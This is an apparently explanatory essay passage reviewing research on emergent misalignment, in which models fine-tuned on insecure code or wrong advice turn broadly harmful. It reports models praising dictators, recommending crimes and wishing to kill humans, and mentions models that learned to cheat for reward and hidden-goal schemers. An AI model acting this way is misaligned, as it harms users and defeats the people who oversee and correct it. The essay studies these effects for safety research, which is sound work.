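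### How far fine-tuning is conditioning

For one kind of training, there is an exact result. Developers often use a reward function to score a model's texts, and train the model to increase its expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from its starting point. The penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible model under this objective gives each text x the probability

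π*(x) = π0(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where π0(x) is the pretrained model's probability for x, r(x) is the reward, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. This is Bayes' rule, with the pretrained model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Two texts with the same reward keep the ratio they had before training. If the reward only rules out some texts and treats the rest alike, the formula becomes zulupineapple's recipe of discarding and rescaling. Without the penalty, the best model would produce only the texts with the highest reward, however unlikely they were before.

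Real training only approximates this optimum, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) treats whether the result holds in practice as an open question. The result also doesn't cover supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, usually with no penalty for moving away from the original model. Finally, the formula concerns texts, so if every training request is about code, it determines the ideal answers only to those requests.

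Evidence about code can affect other subjects only if it is also evidence about something they share with code. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that they share the assistant's character. A model that predicts human text well has learned to imitate many kinds of people and fictional characters. Each fine-tuning example is then evidence about what sort of character would give that answer to that request. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this account is. Treating fine-tuning as conditioning on a character is an interpretation that no theorem establishes.

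### Insecure code and harmful answers

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on 6,000 programming requests, each with an answer that contained a security hole. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. They praised dictators and recommended crimes, and one wished it could kill humans who were dangerous to it.

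*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with 6% of answers to 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower figure is probably the better guide to how common such answers were. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) names OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct as the most affected models.

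Betley and colleagues also ran two controls. Fine-tuning on secure code did not cause broad misalignment. The misalignment also largely disappeared when they kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as a security course.

This second control shows that the insecure code alone did not cause the harmful answers, because the models had learned to produce nearly the same code in both cases. Neither set of examples included a question about dictators, so neither determined the answers to such questions. Under a uniform prior over functions, changing the request would not have affected those answers. It did affect them here, presumably because the pretrained model had learned different associations for the two kinds of exchange.

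As an example with invented numbers, suppose that fine-tuning were conditioning and that the assistant had a 1% prior probability of being malicious. Suppose also that an honest assistant puts a security hole in one answer in 1,000, and a malicious one in half of its answers. A single insecure answer then multiplies the odds of malice by 500, from 1:99 to about 5:1. If the user asked for insecure code, both kinds of assistant would supply it, so the odds would stay at 1:99.

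Six thousand independent examples of this kind would leave no practical doubt that the assistant was malicious, yet most of the fine-tuned models' answers were still harmless. A malicious character might answer many questions normally, and carelessness could also explain bad code, but fine-tuning doesn't seem to weigh evidence as strictly as Bayes' rule requires.

Giordani compared the gradients that the two sets of examples produce in the Qwen model. Although the answers were identical, gradients from different sets often pointed in unrelated or opposite directions. But Giordani first subtracted the average gradient, which removes much of what the two sets have in common. Nadaf found that the first training step on either set moved a smaller Qwen model towards harmful answers by nearly the same amount. The additional effect of the insecure set was only about 7% of the shared effect. Ordinary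 friendly chat moved the model slightly further than insecure code did, so most of this movement had little to do with bad intent.

After 375 training steps, Nadaf's models gave harmful answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time when trained on the insecure set and 4.5% to 8.0% when trained on the teaching version. The original control result therefore did not reproduce on this model, and may depend on model size or training length.

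### Characters learned from pretraining text

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. The team generated 6,000 questions for each subject, with correct and incorrect answers. Every set of incorrect answers produced broad misalignment, and none of the correct sets did.

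To find out what had changed inside the model, they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into separate features. They trained it on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data and looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning. In ordinary text, the feature with the strongest effect on misalignment responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give harmful answers, and weakening it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%.

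Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate bad characters during pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens this imitation because it makes those answers more likely. On their account, the model also takes on the rest of the characters' behaviour.

When Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward the reasoning model o3-mini for incorrect answers, it too became broadly misaligned, even though a reward carries much less information than a written answer. They take this as a sign that broad misalignment is "easy to specify". In terms of a prior, it takes only a few bits of evidence to select behaviour that already has a fairly high probability.

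### Why training finds the broad change

A model could also pass by writing insecure code and behaving well everywhere else. In the cat-picture test, a program needed extra instructions to behave badly outside the test. Here, a model may instead need extra instructions to behave well outside it. If the pretrained model already contains a malicious character, making the model malicious everywhere is a small change, while limiting the malice to code requires an added condition.

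*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anna Soligo and colleagues compared the two solutions directly and found the broad one much easier to reach, as measured by efficiency and stability. An efficient solution fits the examples with a small change to the weights, and a stable one still fits them after small disturbances.

Zhang and colleagues tried to reach a narrower solution by varying the learning rate schedule while training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice. They looked for pairs of runs in which one run had both a lower training loss and better behaviour on other subjects than the other. The largest such difference in behaviour was about 17 points out of 100 with 24 test questions, but about 2 points with 320, so the large differences were probably noise. The experiment covers one model and one set of examples, and all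 the runs may have ended at much the same solution.

Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that covers neural networks, gives a possible reason for preferring a simpler solution. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, use it to compare two regions of weight space, one around a simple but misaligned solution and one around a complex but aligned one. Leaving out smaller terms, the natural logarithm of the posterior odds for the simple solution is

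n × (L_complex − L_simple) + (λ_complex − λ_simple) × ln n,

where n is the number of examples, L is the average loss on them, and λ measures complexity. Suppose that the simple solution's loss is higher by 0.001 and its λ is lower by 2. With 6,000 examples, the odds are about 90,000 to 1 in its favour, while with 100,000 examples the more accurate solution wins overwhelmingly. If both fit equally well, more examples of the same kind only strengthen the preference for the simple one. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues caution that gradient descent doesn't necessarily find the weights that the posterior favours.

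In this theory, simple solutions lie in broad, flat regions of the loss. Nadaf looked for such flatness in the directions that correspond to a reckless rather than a cautious speaker, and found none. The loss rose with the square of the distance, as it does in random directions, but with about seven times the total curvature. This counts against the idea that a character changes easily because the loss is flat in those directions. But Nadaf measured the model before fine-tuning, so the result doesn't directly compare the regions around finished broad and narrow solutions.

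Nadaf also removed these directions from the model's internal activity throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. The rate of harmful answers to other questions fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the directions to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised the rate to as high as 45.4%. However, the model trained without the directions also failed to learn the bad advice itself, so blocking the broad solution did not produce the narrow one.

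### Other explanations

Giordani argues that fine-tuning on insecure code erodes a model's earlier safety training and so brings back the pretrained model's behaviour. In one example, the pretrained model and the model fine-tuned on insecure code both assigned a fairly high probability to a harmful answer, while the ordinary chat model assigned it a much lower one.

The erosion of safety training alone doesn't explain the results well. Wang and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o without safety training, which initially had a misalignment score of only 7%, from a few narrow areas. Training it on incorrect answers made it about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version became. Zhang and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with their pretrained ancestors question by question. On their two larger question sets, the two models' scores differed reliably in ten of twelve comparisons, and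 the average correlation between them was only 0.30.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They think that talk of an evil persona misses how much depends on the training data. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's internal representation of each of 822 prompts was from the average training prompt. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and data. When they instead told a model to act evil, the correlation almost vanished on average. Rewriting the training examples from advice into code, or from code into advice, cut misalignment by about half.

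The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because Li and colleagues averaged over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer that gave the best result. Distance predicts where harmful answers will appear, but it doesn't explain why the model learned to be harmful instead of merely bad at code. A malicious character that is more active on familiar kinds of request would produce the same pattern.

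Still, the result is a strong objection to the idea that fine-tuning switches the whole model to one evil character. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with harmful examples from three subjects and four tasks. A model that learned to tutor badly in one subject usually tutored badly in others too, but the effect on different tasks, such as summarising, was weaker.

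Fine-tuning may also damage the model's ability to portray distinct characters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compared the questionnaire answers that models gave while playing various roles, and suggests that harmful fine-tuning made their portrayals cruder. This damage could occur alongside a shift towards a darker character.

### What human text does to untested behaviour

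Whichever explanation is right, these experiments are a counterexample to zulupineapple's claim that most minds share only the properties they were selected for. The training examples selected for insecure code, but the models that learned to write it also tended to praise dictators. A pretrained model is the distribution that developers start from, although zulupineapple could fairly call it convoluted, since specifying it takes billions of numbers.

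The result doesn't apply to length-based priors. Under those, insecure code and praise for dictators would go together only if using the same part for both made a program shorter. In a language model, the link probably comes from human text, in which the same sorts of people do both. The harmful answers were also easy to spot, so they are weak evidence of how often training would produce a schemer that hides its goals.

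If human text is responsible, changing that text should change the behaviour. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by pretraining four 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), varying only the material about AI. Two of the models received extra documents, which made up about 1% of their training text. Each model was then asked what an AI assistant would do in various situations, with one good and one bad option. The table gives the share of bad choices.

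| Text about AI | Questions the extra documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The benefit of the good examples lasted through later training. After identical safety training and with a prompt that asked for good behaviour, the model with extra good examples made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary one. A better starting point might still give little protection against fine-tuning on harmful examples. In the invented example above, if malice were a hundred times less likely at the start, a second insecure answer would more than make up the difference.

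Askin and colleagues varied the prior more directly, in a small artificial language where each task had two possible answers, neither harmful in itself. They pretrained a small model on different mixtures of the two answers, trained it to give the first answer everywhere, then trained it to give the second answer to one task in one setting and measured how far that answer spread to other settings. As the second answer's share of the pretraining examples rose from 32.5% to 100%, the spread stayed between 15% and 18% for the easiest task but rose from about 7% to 15% for the hardest. The prior therefore mattered more where the model had learned the task less well.

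Another approach is to change what a model has learned to associate with bad behaviour. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes work at Anthropic by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues on emergent misalignment in models that had learned to cheat for reward. Training on documents that broke the association between cheating and bad behaviour in general eliminated the broad misalignment. This is some of the best evidence that learned associations cause misalignment to spread, because the training changed the association itself. The same team found that standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chat-like conversations, but the model remained misaligned when it worked as an agent.
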